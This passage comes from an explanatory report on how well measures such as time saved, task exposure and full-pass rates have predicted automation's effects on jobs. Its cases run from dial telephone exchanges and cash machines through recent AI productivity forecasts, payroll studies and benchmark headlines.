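| 2018, a novel | Neural | −27% |
| 2023, mostly marketing | Neural | About −40% |

The texts differ too much for this to be a reliable trend, but post-editing was clearly worthwhile for some kinds of work by about 2010, when general machine translation was still far from publishable. Even in Terribile's data from 2019 to 2021, two people worked on every post-edited text before a client published it. A forecast that companies would wait for publishable output would therefore have been off by at least a decade. The full-pass rate was a good guide for METEO, however, because the task was narrow and the system could usually detect what it couldn't translate.

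Editing time was also the better predictor of pay, though a rough one. Faster work gives clients a reason to offer less per word, but it doesn't determine how clients and translators split the gain. ALPAC's translators were willing to take a large pay cut without any gain in speed.

Time saved was less useful for predicting the number of translation jobs. If every text took 40% less time, the volume of paid translation would have to grow by about two thirds to keep the same number of translators busy. The number of translators stopped growing much around 2010 but didn't fall until later, so either demand must have grown or many texts must still have been translated without post-editing.

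The recent fall in employment could mean that each translator now edits more text, or that more clients publish AI translations without an editor. Publishable output would be the better predictor in the second case, because a client who can use the text as it is has no reason to hire anyone. Employment would fall in either case, but records of how much text clients publish unedited could show which is happening.

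## Telephone exchanges and cash machines: one task automated, different fates for the job

Dial telephone exchanges connected local calls and cash machines paid out withdrawals without an employee checking each one, a standard that general machine translation rarely met. Finishing a task reliably was not enough to predict displacement. US cities that switched to dial lost at least half of their young operators almost at once, while the number of bank tellers held steady or rose for decades after the first cash machine.

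### Dial service, city by city

Before dial service, a caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. On a dial telephone, each turn sent an electrical signal that moved switches at the exchange until the call was connected. Operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and requests for information. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Its engineers expected the equipment to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%.

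Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured what happened when a city converted to dial service. Similar places often converted at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town 10 miles away, converted in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They used census records to compare changes in 261 cities that converted by 1940 with changes in about 2,600 that did not. They left out cities of more than 100,000 people, which usually converted one district at a time.

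AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women. After a city converted, the number of these women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Converting cities tended to be larger than the others, but the comparison adjusts for population, and young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the conversions. The engineers' projection for large cities was roughly right for these smaller ones too.

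### Existing operators and later entrants

Many operators changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used online family trees to follow them from one census to the next. Operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later than similar operators in other cities, a drop of about a third. The effect looks small because most operators soon left the job anyway, with turnover as high as 40% a year. Operators over 25 fared worse and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation rose by about 10 points.

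Young women who reached working age after the conversion did better. Out of every 1,000 with jobs, about 15 fewer were operators, but about eight more were waitresses, five more typists or secretaries, and one more a beautician. The share of young women with jobs hardly changed, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out, at the usual 5% level, that every lost operator job meant one fewer young woman in work. The new jobs paid slightly less on average.

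Feigenbaum and Gross think other employers found uses for the workers telephone companies no longer needed, because most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This happened less in manufacturing cities and in places the Great Depression hit hard.

National figures give a very different impression from the city comparisons. The two middle rows in this table are calculated from census percentages that Feigenbaum and Gross report:

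| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AT&T's telephones on dial | Almost none | 32% | 60% |
| Operators at telephone companies | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Of these, white American-born women aged 16–25 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| Of these, everyone else | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |
| Switchboard operators at other employers | 6,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |

Telephone companies employed 35% more operators in 1930 than in 1920, even though almost a third of AT&T's telephones had switched to dial. The network was growing fast, and cities without dial kept hiring. A forecaster looking only at the 1930 national total could have concluded that dial service did not harm operators. By 1940, the number of young women working as operators had fallen by about 60% from 1930, partly because of the Depression, while the number of other operators had continued to rise. The calls that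 still needed a person were harder, and companies preferred experienced staff for them.

### Why conversion took until 1978

Almon Strowger invented mechanical switching in 1889, but for nearly 30 years the technology's shortcomings gave AT&T good reason to wait. Its early tests showed no real savings, and the equipment didn't match operators on speed and errors until the 1910s. AT&T recommended it for large cities in 1917. At a congressional hearing in 1940, a speaker warned that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years". Mechanization was completed 38 years later, in June 1978, when Santa Catalina Island in California, with about 2,000 residents, switched to dial.

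Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay partly to how much of AT&T's business depended on operators. Replacing them in a city meant changing many other things:

- **Billing:** operators had timed calls and written the tickets, so the company needed another way to do both.
- **Telephone numbers:** callers in large cities gave an exchange name and four digits, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters on the dial.
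- **Customers:** everyone needed a new telephone, a new directory and instruction in dialing, which companies gave through demonstrations, radio and movie previews.
- **Buildings and staff:** companies rewired exchanges or built new ones, hired mechanics, and found temporary operators for the months before the change.
- **Prices:** regulators had to approve any increase to pay for the equipment.

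Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, although the final changeover took only minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross also show in a formal model that automating one task can lose money if the machine fits badly with the work around it.

The time-saved formula leaves out these costs because it covers one task at a time. On a local call, dial service saved nearly all of the operator's time, with no output to check or repair. But a company also had to pay a reorganization cost $K$ that did not depend on how many calls it handled. Over the life of the equipment, conversion was worthwhile only if

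$$N \times (\text{saving per call}) > K$$

where $N$ is the number of calls. A small town might never make enough calls to cover $K$, however well the machine worked.

The saving per call was also larger in big cities. An exchange with $Q$ subscribers has $Q(Q-1)/2$ possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about half a million and 45,000 have more than a billion. As exchanges grew, calls had to pass through more operators, and each operator had more of the switchboard to learn. If the cost of manual service grows in proportion to the number of possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, automating a network with ten times as many subscribers saves about 100 times as much. AT&T also worried about running out of workers. In 1930 a writer on its staffing problem predicted that continued growth would soon require most of the eligible young women.

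The spread of dial service fits this explanation. Among the 50 largest cities in the study, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

AT&T's near-monopoly may not explain its slow conversion to automatic exchanges. Having few competitors gave the company less reason to cut costs, but regulators allowed it to earn a return on its capital, which gave it a reason to buy machines. Conversion was also slow in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991), but government postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing companies would have moved.

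### Cash machines and bank branches

A cash machine was easier to introduce because a bank could put one in the wall of a branch and keep its tellers, and customers who disliked the machine could ignore it. The machines still required expensive computer systems, as the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* describes. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* dates the first US machine to 1969 and says that a federal law protecting customers whose cards were stolen or misused helped the machines spread.

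A transaction cost 27 cents with a cash machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to figures from the writer David Oks quoted in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. In 1973 the New York Times reported a prediction that cash machines would replace up to 75% of tellers, according to MX's *ATMs didn't reduce tellers, but today's tech will*.

Bank teller jobs did not decline in the same way for decades after cash machines arrived. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that between 1985 and 2002 the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

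Bessen, an economist at Boston University, gives two reasons in *Toil and Technology* (2015). The first is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

With 35% fewer tellers per branch and 43% more branches, urban banks would have needed 7% fewer tellers than before. Keeping the number of tellers constant would have taken 54% more branches. The rise in the national total must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller towns, or from differences between the sources.

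Bessen's other reason is that the tellers' remaining work became more valuable. As counting cash became less important, banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, particularly owners of small businesses, and sell them other services.

### Whether cash machines caused the new branches

Changes in the law also encouraged banks to open branches. Many states had long limited how many branches a bank could have, or kept out banks from other states. States began relaxing these rules in the 1970s, and a 1994 federal law made it easier for banks to open branches across state lines. Some of the 43% growth would probably have happened without cash machines.

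The effect attributed to the machines depends heavily on how much of that growth they caused. Suppose they account for the whole fall from 20 tellers per branch to 13:

| Share of branch growth due to cash machines | Effect of the machines on urban teller jobs |
|---|---|
| All | −7% |
| Half | −21% |
| None | −35% |

In the last case, cash machines displaced more than a third of urban tellers while deregulation happened to create new jobs. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, acknowledges that deregulation helped bank employment surge between the 1970s and early 1980s, but attributes the later opening of branches to lower costs. His averages can't separate the two causes because they have no comparison group like the cities without dial service. They are better evidence that teller jobs survived than that cash machines didn't displace tellers.

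### Tellers and mobile banking

Teller employment did eventually fall. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that it has dropped by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000, and that job postings have fallen by almost two thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that another 13% of teller jobs, or 44,700, will disappear between 2025 and 2035.

The decline in teller jobs came after customers began banking online and by phone. An older edition of the Bureau's outlook attributed the earlier growth in these jobs to new branches, and said technology was now reducing the number of branches. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* cites a Federal Reserve study that found 19% fewer branches in 2024 than in 2014. David Oks argued in March 2026 that the iPhone reduced teller employment, whereas the cash machine had not.

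Customers can use a phone to pay bills, transfer money and deposit a photographed check, a service that a 2003 federal law made possible. Customers who can do these things at home have little reason to visit a branch, and a bank without branches needs no tellers. But a forecaster who ranked technologies by how well they performed a teller's main task would have put the phone last, because it can't dispense cash.

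Growth in the number of bank branches protected tellers' jobs from the cash machine, but it also made those jobs depend on customers continuing to come in. The demand for branches did not last, so the cash machine's history was reassuring only about the effect of the machine itself.

### The one occupation lost to automation

Bessen checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Others had disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology had made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 occupations were lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence.

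Running the elevator was nearly all of an elevator operator's job. Once passengers could push a button, little remained except greeting visitors and directing them to the right office, and receptionists and security guards took over those tasks (ECN, 2019). But according to Fox News, the automatic elevator dates to 1900, and passengers needed about five more decades to feel comfortable riding without an operator.

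Bessen's count records only whether an occupation disappeared, so an occupation that lost 90% of its workers would still count as a survivor. Telephone operators count as survivors despite the losses that Feigenbaum and Gross found. The count is good evidence against predictions that whole occupations will soon vanish, but weak evidence about how many people will lose work.

### The same machines at two units of work

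The next table applies the measures to all three machines. The full-pass rates are rough judgments, since companies let the machines run without an employee checking each result. The labor share for dial exchanges comes from AT&T's projection, and the share for cash machines comes from the fall in tellers per urban branch.

| | Dial exchange | Cash machine | Automatic elevator |
|---|---|---|---|
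| Task | Connect a local call | Pay out cash | Carry passengers to a floor |
| Full-pass rate on the task | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Full-pass rate on the whole job | 0% | 0% | Near 100% |
| Share of the job's labor covered | 70–80% in large cities | About 35% | Nearly all |
| Speed of adoption | 60% of AT&T's telephones after about 20 years | 60,000 machines after 16 years | About 50 years before passengers accepted it |
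| Jobs | Sharp local losses, hidden at first by national growth | No overall fall for decades | Occupation disappeared |

The share of a job's labor that a machine covers, a kind of partial credit for the whole job, is the only one of the three scores that ranks the elevator, the telephone exchange and the cash machine in the order of their effects on jobs. The full-pass rate on the task is the same for all three machines, so it can't explain why those effects differed. The full-pass rate on the whole job separates the elevator from the other two, but is zero for both of them.

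That share still has to be combined with demand. If a machine removes a share $s$ of the labor needed for each unit of output, output has to grow to $1/(1-s)$ times its old level to keep the same number of people employed:

| | Labor removed per unit | Output needed to keep the same jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Tellers, per urban branch | 35% | 1.5 times |
| Operators in large cities, as AT&T projected | 70–80% | 3.3 to 5 times |
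| Weavers in the 19th century | 98% | 50 times |

In weaving, the most extreme case, Bessen reports that power looms cut the human work in each yard of cloth by 98%, but factories ended up employing more weavers because cheaper cloth sold so much more. A forecast based on the share of labor automated would have been badly wrong. Dial service was much less likely to increase demand in this way. Feigenbaum and Gross found that it had little effect on productivity, and that AT&T adopted it mainly to slow the rise in costs as its network grew.

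None of these scores measures how quickly companies will adopt a machine. Dial exchanges did most of an operator's work and needed no checking, but AT&T took almost 60 years to install them everywhere because it had to reorganize service city by city and saved little in small towns. Automatic elevators required less reorganization, but their adoption still depended on passengers being willing to ride without an operator.

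AI agents might avoid some of these costs, because they can often use the same email, spreadsheets and databases as the employees they work with, whereas AT&T had to change the telephones at the other end when it connected a switch to its network. But an employer who wants an agent to take over a task completely may still have to decide who handles exceptions, who answers for mistakes, and where to record facts that employees have kept in their heads. When a test gives the agent a clear brief and all the files, the people who designed it have already done much of that work.

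## Economy-wide forecasts from whole jobs, exposure and time saved

Economists forecasting AI's effect on all jobs can't wait to study each occupation separately, so they estimate how much of every occupation's work AI could do and add up the results. The best-known forecast of this kind is 13 years old, which is old enough to compare with what happened.

### Whole jobs at risk: 47% or 9%

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from job traits, such as the need for originality or persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.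 They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability above 70% as at high risk.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied to Frey and Osborne in a 2016 OECD paper that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in a survey of workers' actual tasks, only 24% of these clerks did their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. When Arntz and colleagues based the risk on each worker's tasks, the high-risk share of US jobs fell from Frey and Osborne's 47% to 9%. They assumed no change in the technology, so the drop comes from assessing individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations. The OECD's 2018 estimate for the United States was 10%, according to the New Statesman, which also reports that Frey still considered his study "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

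Both papers estimated what machines could do and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. If their risk scores are useful, though, high-risk occupations should have done worse than the others. Three tests suggest that they did, but only slightly:

- ITIF (2022), a technology think tank critical of the 47% forecast, compared Frey and Osborne's scores with US job growth from 2013 to 2021. The correlation was −0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation between occupations. Insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk list, grew by 16.4%, while recreational therapists, at the bottom, shrank by 8.9%.
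- The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* used a task-based measure like Arntz and colleagues'. Over about a decade, employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones.
- Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that between 2019 and 2024 employment fell by 3% on average in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones.

The last result is weak evidence against the ranking because it depends on a single occupation. Broady and colleagues could match only 70 occupations, and their high-risk average seems to weight each one equally, regardless of how many people work in it. The number of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne rated 98% likely to be automated, increased by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average is also about −6%. Telemarketers and switchboard operators, two of the more plausible candidates for automation,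 both declined by around half.

The task-based measure therefore had some value for ranking jobs, but employment grew even in its high-risk group. Wages also rose in every risk group that Broady and colleagues studied. Frey and Osborne's two-decade period runs until 2033, so large losses could still come, but the 47% figure was not a useful predictor of employment in the first decade.

Radiology is a well-known case of a forecaster treating one task as the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The next year a Stanford model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. But Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US diagnostic radiology training programs were offering a record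 1,208 places. She cited a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Even if AI took over all of that work, a 56% rise in demand would keep the same number of radiologists busy. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a radiologist who spends less time on routine scans can give more attention to difficult diagnoses, which makes the remaining work more valuable.

### Tasks that AI could do in half the time

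After ChatGPT appeared, forecasters began estimating how much time AI could save. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. People and GPT-4 judged which tasks qualified, without timing anyone doing them.

The results depend heavily on what software surrounds the model. With a language model alone, 1.8% of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed. With the extra software that developers had built or were likely to build, the share was over 46%. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites this figure as support for predictions of large job losses. The figure is close to Frey and Osborne's 47% but means something very different, because a person may still do every exposed task.

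The halving rule also reduces time saved, a continuous quantity, to a pass or fail. The bookkeeper's original batch of reports, with a saving of 48%, would miss the threshold. The near-miss batch, with 58%, would meet it even though its full-pass rate is zero. A forecaster who knows only that a task is exposed can't tell whether AI saves half the time on it or nearly all.

Some researchers express exposure in dollars. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics estimates that current AI could do work equivalent to about $1.4 trillion a year in US wages. Employers would save less than this if they had to pay for the AI and for people to check its output.

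### From minutes saved to economic growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, offered a simple way to get from tasks to growth in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He forecast total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain is approximately:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

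For the first term, Acemoglu started with exposed tasks, which make up about 20% of the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6%. For the second, he took an average labor saving of 27% from two studies, one of them the study of customer support agents. Since labor is only about 53% of the cost of the affected tasks, the overall saving is 14.4%. The result is:

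$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

This is a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Anthropic's forecast is far higher. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company had Claude read 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken an average of about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI had cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, US labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year.

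Labor productivity also rises when firms invest in more capital, so the two forecasts use different measures. On Acemoglu's measure, Anthropic's would be about 11% over the decade. Most of the gap comes from two assumptions, as a rough calculation with Acemoglu's formula shows:

| Share of exposed work for which firms use AI | Labor saved on that work | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
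| 23% (Acemoglu) | 27% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
| 23% | 80% (Anthropic) | 2.0% |
| 100% (Anthropic) | 27% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 80% | 8.5% |

The assumption about adoption matters slightly more than the one about time saved, and both of Anthropic's assumptions look too high for a central forecast. A conversation doesn't show how long the user spent checking the answer, or whether the user threw it away. On GDPval, review took 27% as long as doing the task by hand, and adding that much checking would reduce an 80% saving to 53%. But Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% saving comes from tools that are now several years old, and his forecast assumes the saving won't grow.

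Productivity growth has so far not departed from recent levels, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). This fits Acemoglu's forecast, because the gain he forecasts is too small to detect in national statistics. It would also fit Anthropic's forecast if most of the gain arrived late in the decade.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) instead estimates lost wages for each US state on a website announced in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). The announcement cites the Remote Labor Index's automation rate, then 15.8%, as evidence of what agents can do, but the inputs it lists for the estimates are the job cuts that companies attribute to AI and the average salaries of the affected workers.

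Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. If each job paid $90,000, the figure CAIS gives for a software engineer, the lost pay would be about $9 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the $1.4 trillion of work that AI could supposedly do. CAIS acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out new jobs and re-employment, so the lost pay is counted as if nobody found other work. An engineer who finds a similar job after four months loses $30,000 instead of $90,000. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring without announcing cuts.

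### Why firms may stop at partial automation

Acemoglu took his 23% from an earlier study of computer vision, software that interprets images. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by some of the same researchers, gives a comparable figure of 11%. This is the share of pay for vision-related tasks that individual firms could profitably automate, and most of the saving comes from automating only part of a task. Replacing 23% with 11% would halve Acemoglu's forecast to about 0.3%.

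Li and colleagues argue that a model becomes more accurate as its developer adds data and computing power, but that each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. A firm should therefore stop paying for accuracy when the next gain would cost more than the labor it saves, and leave the rest of the task to a person.

Suppose a manufacturer spends $100,000 a year on inspecting parts and can choose among three vision systems. The last column shows the gain for each firm if 20 similar firms share the cost:

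| System | Annual cost | Labor saved | Net gain, one firm | Net gain per firm, cost shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $59,500 |
| 99% accurate | $40,000 | $85,000 | $45,000 | $83,000 |
| 99.9% accurate, no inspector needed | $160,000 | $100,000 | −$60,000 | $92,000 |

A firm that pays for its own system should buy the least accurate one and keep its inspectors. If firms share the cost, full automation becomes the best choice for all of them. Li and colleagues' model also shows that far more automation is worthwhile when one provider serves every firm that does a task, and firms that adopt it typically automate most of the task.

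At least for language models, this weakens their conclusion that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome. The developer of a general-purpose model can spread its costs over millions of users, so the sharing column may be the better guide. Partial automation could still last if the final errors depend on facts that only one firm has, such as its customers' unwritten preferences.

Li and colleagues estimate how much labor each level of accuracy saves by measuring how much uncertainty the software leaves for a person to resolve. Suppose an inspector has to identify one of 16 equally likely defects, which takes four yes-or-no questions. If the software narrows the list to two, only one question remains, so the inspector has three quarters less work. This is a form of partial credit, and it assumes that the inspector can trust the shortlist. If the shortlist sometimes omits the actual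 defect, the inspector may have to consider all 16 anyway.

### How pay depends on the remaining tasks

Partial automation can raise or lower pay. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* that the direction depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less skill than the ones machines take over. Their main example, as Krass describes it in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, compares two jobs that computers changed over the past 40 years. Accounting clerks lost routine work and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people could do the job, and wages rose while the number of clerks fell. Inventory clerks were left with simpler work, such as counting and weighing stock. More people could do that work, so the number of clerks grew and their wages fell.

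If both jobs had the same share of automatable tasks, an exposure score would give them the same forecast. A full-pass rate would be no better, because it doesn't show whether the failed tasks were the ones that require expertise.

Gans discusses a more optimistic argument from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". For this to keep everyone employed, people would have to buy ten times as much of whatever the workers produce. That might happen for software, but it seems much less likely for tax returns, since most people need only one a year however cheap it is. A forecast that holds job titles fixed would also leave out changes to the jobs themselves. Gans points out that employers may redesign a job, for example by splitting a radiologist's remaining duties between a doctor who consults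 and a specialist who monitors the AI.

### Success rates on thousands of tasks

Capability forecasts also disagree about how gradual progress will be. On METR's software tasks, success drops steeply as tasks get longer, so each new model can suddenly do work that earlier models could not. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for ordinary office work.

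The researchers began with official descriptions of US occupations, kept the tasks on which GPT-4 thought a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote realistic examples of those tasks. Each of 41 models attempted some of the examples. Workers with experience of the task then rated the outputs from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the output was minimally sufficient without edits. The share of outputs rated 7 or higher is a kind of full-pass rate, although the raters gave an overall judgment and had no professional's work to compare the outputs with.

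The models reached this standard 60% of the time, average-worker quality 49.7% of the time, and superior quality 27% of the time. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.02 - 0.27\log_{10}T)}}$$

With the human time $T$ in minutes, this gives 68% for a ten-minute task and 57% for a ten-hour one. If a model succeeds half the time at some length, its success rate on tasks ten times as long is still 43%. With the illustrative slope used earlier for METR's curve, that rate would be 9%.

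The flat curve makes time horizons misleading for this kind of work. Success falls by only about two percentage points when a task's length doubles, so a model that improves by two points can do tasks twice as long at the old success rate. Mertens and colleagues report that the task length models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's 3.6 months, but success rates rise by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

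Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 leading models will succeed on 88–97% of these tasks. They call this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress doesn't slow. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so models would take until 2036 to 2039 to go from 70% success to the 99% that the bookkeeper's client would need before skipping the check. But the data end with models from the third quarter of 2025. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate has risen steeply since then, so newer models may already be ahead of the trend.

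The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference from METR's results. Mertens and colleagues used text tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, and a rater can accept a long memo with a small flaw, whereas a small flaw in a long program may make it fail its test. However, the July results for the Remote Labor Index also showed little relationship between task length and success, on very different work. METR's steep curve may therefore be unusual, which makes it risky to apply to other occupations.

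### Time saved and pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) provide one of the best tests of whether time saved changes pay or employment. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

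By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Users earned more than non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the study, reports that 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

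One reason is that the average saving was small. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated it at 3% of working time in an earlier version of the study. If all of that saving had gone into pay, the study could have detected it. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some of those tasks existed only because of AI, such as reviewing its output or, for teachers, detecting AI-generated homework.

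The clearest change was that chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations, particularly into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People who change occupation often get a raise, so this is weak evidence that chatbots caused the extra growth.

The study is strong evidence against large early effects on pay, but it covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show what agents that finish a day's work would do. It could also miss an effect that reached both users and non-users, although Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign that exposed occupations as a whole had fallen behind.

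### Young workers in exposed occupations

US payroll records show a larger change among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their 2025 study through June 2026, using monthly records for several million employees and sorting occupations into fifths by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

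Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and employment rose by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, since the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate two kinds of exposure. In some occupations users mostly hand tasks over to the model, and in others they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users often handed tasks over. Where users often worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is the closest the payroll data come to comparing completion with time saved, and it suggests that AI displaces workers whose tasks people are willing to delegate. It doesn't show that the model did those tasks well, because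 a user can hand over a task and get a poor result.

Whether AI caused the decline is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the results as descriptive, and the gap shrinks considerably when they allow for differences in education:

| Adjustment | Job growth of workers aged 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
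| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

The last estimate is not statistically significant. A weak job market for all new graduates could produce this pattern without AI. But AI may hurt graduates in particular because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, and the adjustment would then remove part of the real effect. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The decline is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll sample.

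The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes other studies, which reach conflicting conclusions. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work explains the drop in junior hiring, although in the payroll data it explains only a small part. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that US firms adopting AI cut junior employment relative to other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard also see young people's employment falling in exposed Danish occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. The US study infers adoption from job advertisements, while the Danish study asks workers. The Danish result is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that each firm replaces its own juniors with AI. It is easier to reconcile with firms holding back on hiring because they expect better AI soon.

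Layoff statistics would miss much of this, because a graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job. The Next Web's *California built a tool to catch AI killing jobs* (2026) describes a state tracker that in June showed no mass layoffs but some warning signs in the Bay Area and among college-educated workers.

### Adoption in late 2026

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing the share is above 60%. Gallup's third-quarter survey found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. The Census figure is probably lower because it counts a five-person shop the same as a company with thousands of employees.

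AI is widely used but has not yet had a comparable effect on profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

These figures allow a rough check on the growth forecasts. If the 53% of employees who use AI each saved 3% of their time, as Danish users did, the total would be 1.6% of working time. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to labor productivity, provided people spent the saved time on equally useful work. On the same measure, Acemoglu's forecast comes to about 0.1 points and Anthropic's to 1.8. The 3% is the least reliable number here because it comes from 2024 chatbots. A new survey of time saved that accounts for the time people spend checking and repairing agents' work would narrow the range of forecasts more than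 another exposure score would.

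## How published scores shape public expectations

Most people learn the results of AI agent tests from a number in a headline rather than from the papers. In autumn 2025, two results published five weeks apart seemed to contradict each other. GDPval suggested that AI was close to doing professional work, while the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none.

### Four headlines

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* covered GDPval in September 2025. Axios reported that graders had rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time, and that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply. The headline overstates this result, because graders preferred the professional's version in more than half of the comparisons. Axios noted that the speed figure left out human oversight, but didn't say how much that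 matters. When OpenAI's researchers included the time spent reviewing and redoing work, GPT-5 made an expert only 1.12 times as fast.

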